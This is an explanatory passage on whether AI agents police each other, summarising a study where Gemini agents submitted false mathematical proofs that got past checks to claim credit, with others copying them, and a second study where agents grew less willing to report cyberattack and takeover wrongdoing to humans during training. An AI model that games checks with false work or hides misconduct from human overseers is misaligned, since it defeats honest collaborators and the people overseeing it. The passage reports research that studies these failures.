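*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, September 2026) describes a study that bears on what models do when they witness misconduct. Researchers at Google DeepMind set 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove mathematical theorems together. The agents had 71 problems, a public message board, private messages, a shared library of finished proofs and a channel for reporting faults. The researchers told them not to cheat but gave no instructions about what to do if others did.

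Some agents cheated, and by the end 14 per cent had joined in, 24 per cent had objected and 62 per cent had never noticed. Nearly two-thirds of the agents that knew about the cheating therefore spoke out against it.

One agent discovered the cheating after losing a hard problem to a false proof. It warned others in private messages, filed formal reports and eventually stopped working until someone put things right. A second agent raised the matter on the public board. It confirmed that false proofs could get through, told others not to submit any, filed a report and left the simulation. Other agents began to examine suspicious proofs more closely. Several proposed better ways to check that a proof established the intended theorem, and some argued that cheats should lose their credit and that the affected problems should be reopened.

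These objections did not stop the cheating, because the objectors couldn't remove a false proof, block another agent or impose a penalty, and nobody was watching the reporting channel at the time. Cheating agents eventually used false proofs to claim all 34 problems that the group had not already solved. Some agents that had begun honestly started to cheat when they saw that it worked. As in Masclet's experiment with strangers, disapproval without a penalty did little to restrain those who stood to gain by ignoring it.

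The objectors solved part of the problem of second-order free riding, because they spent time on warnings and reports that they could have spent on proofs. They also proposed remedies for the whole group instead of only complaining about their own losses. In people, this would be a sign of indignation. But the agents had learned from human writing in which scientists who discover fraud report it, and the instructions described them as researchers at a conference. They may have been doing what a researcher in such a story would do, which is close to how Leibo and colleagues think people follow norms too.

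Further training can change how readily agents report others. Zarov and colleagues tested their model in three situations where agents discovered wrongdoing. At every stage of training, no agent joined a cyberattack or tried to take control from humans, and at least 99 per cent of those asked to sign a doctored safety report declined. But in the cyberattack and takeover scenarios, agents became less likely to tell a human about the wrongdoing as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training had never rewarded agents for reporting anything to people outside the group. They have not isolated the cause, but they plan to try rewarding such reports.
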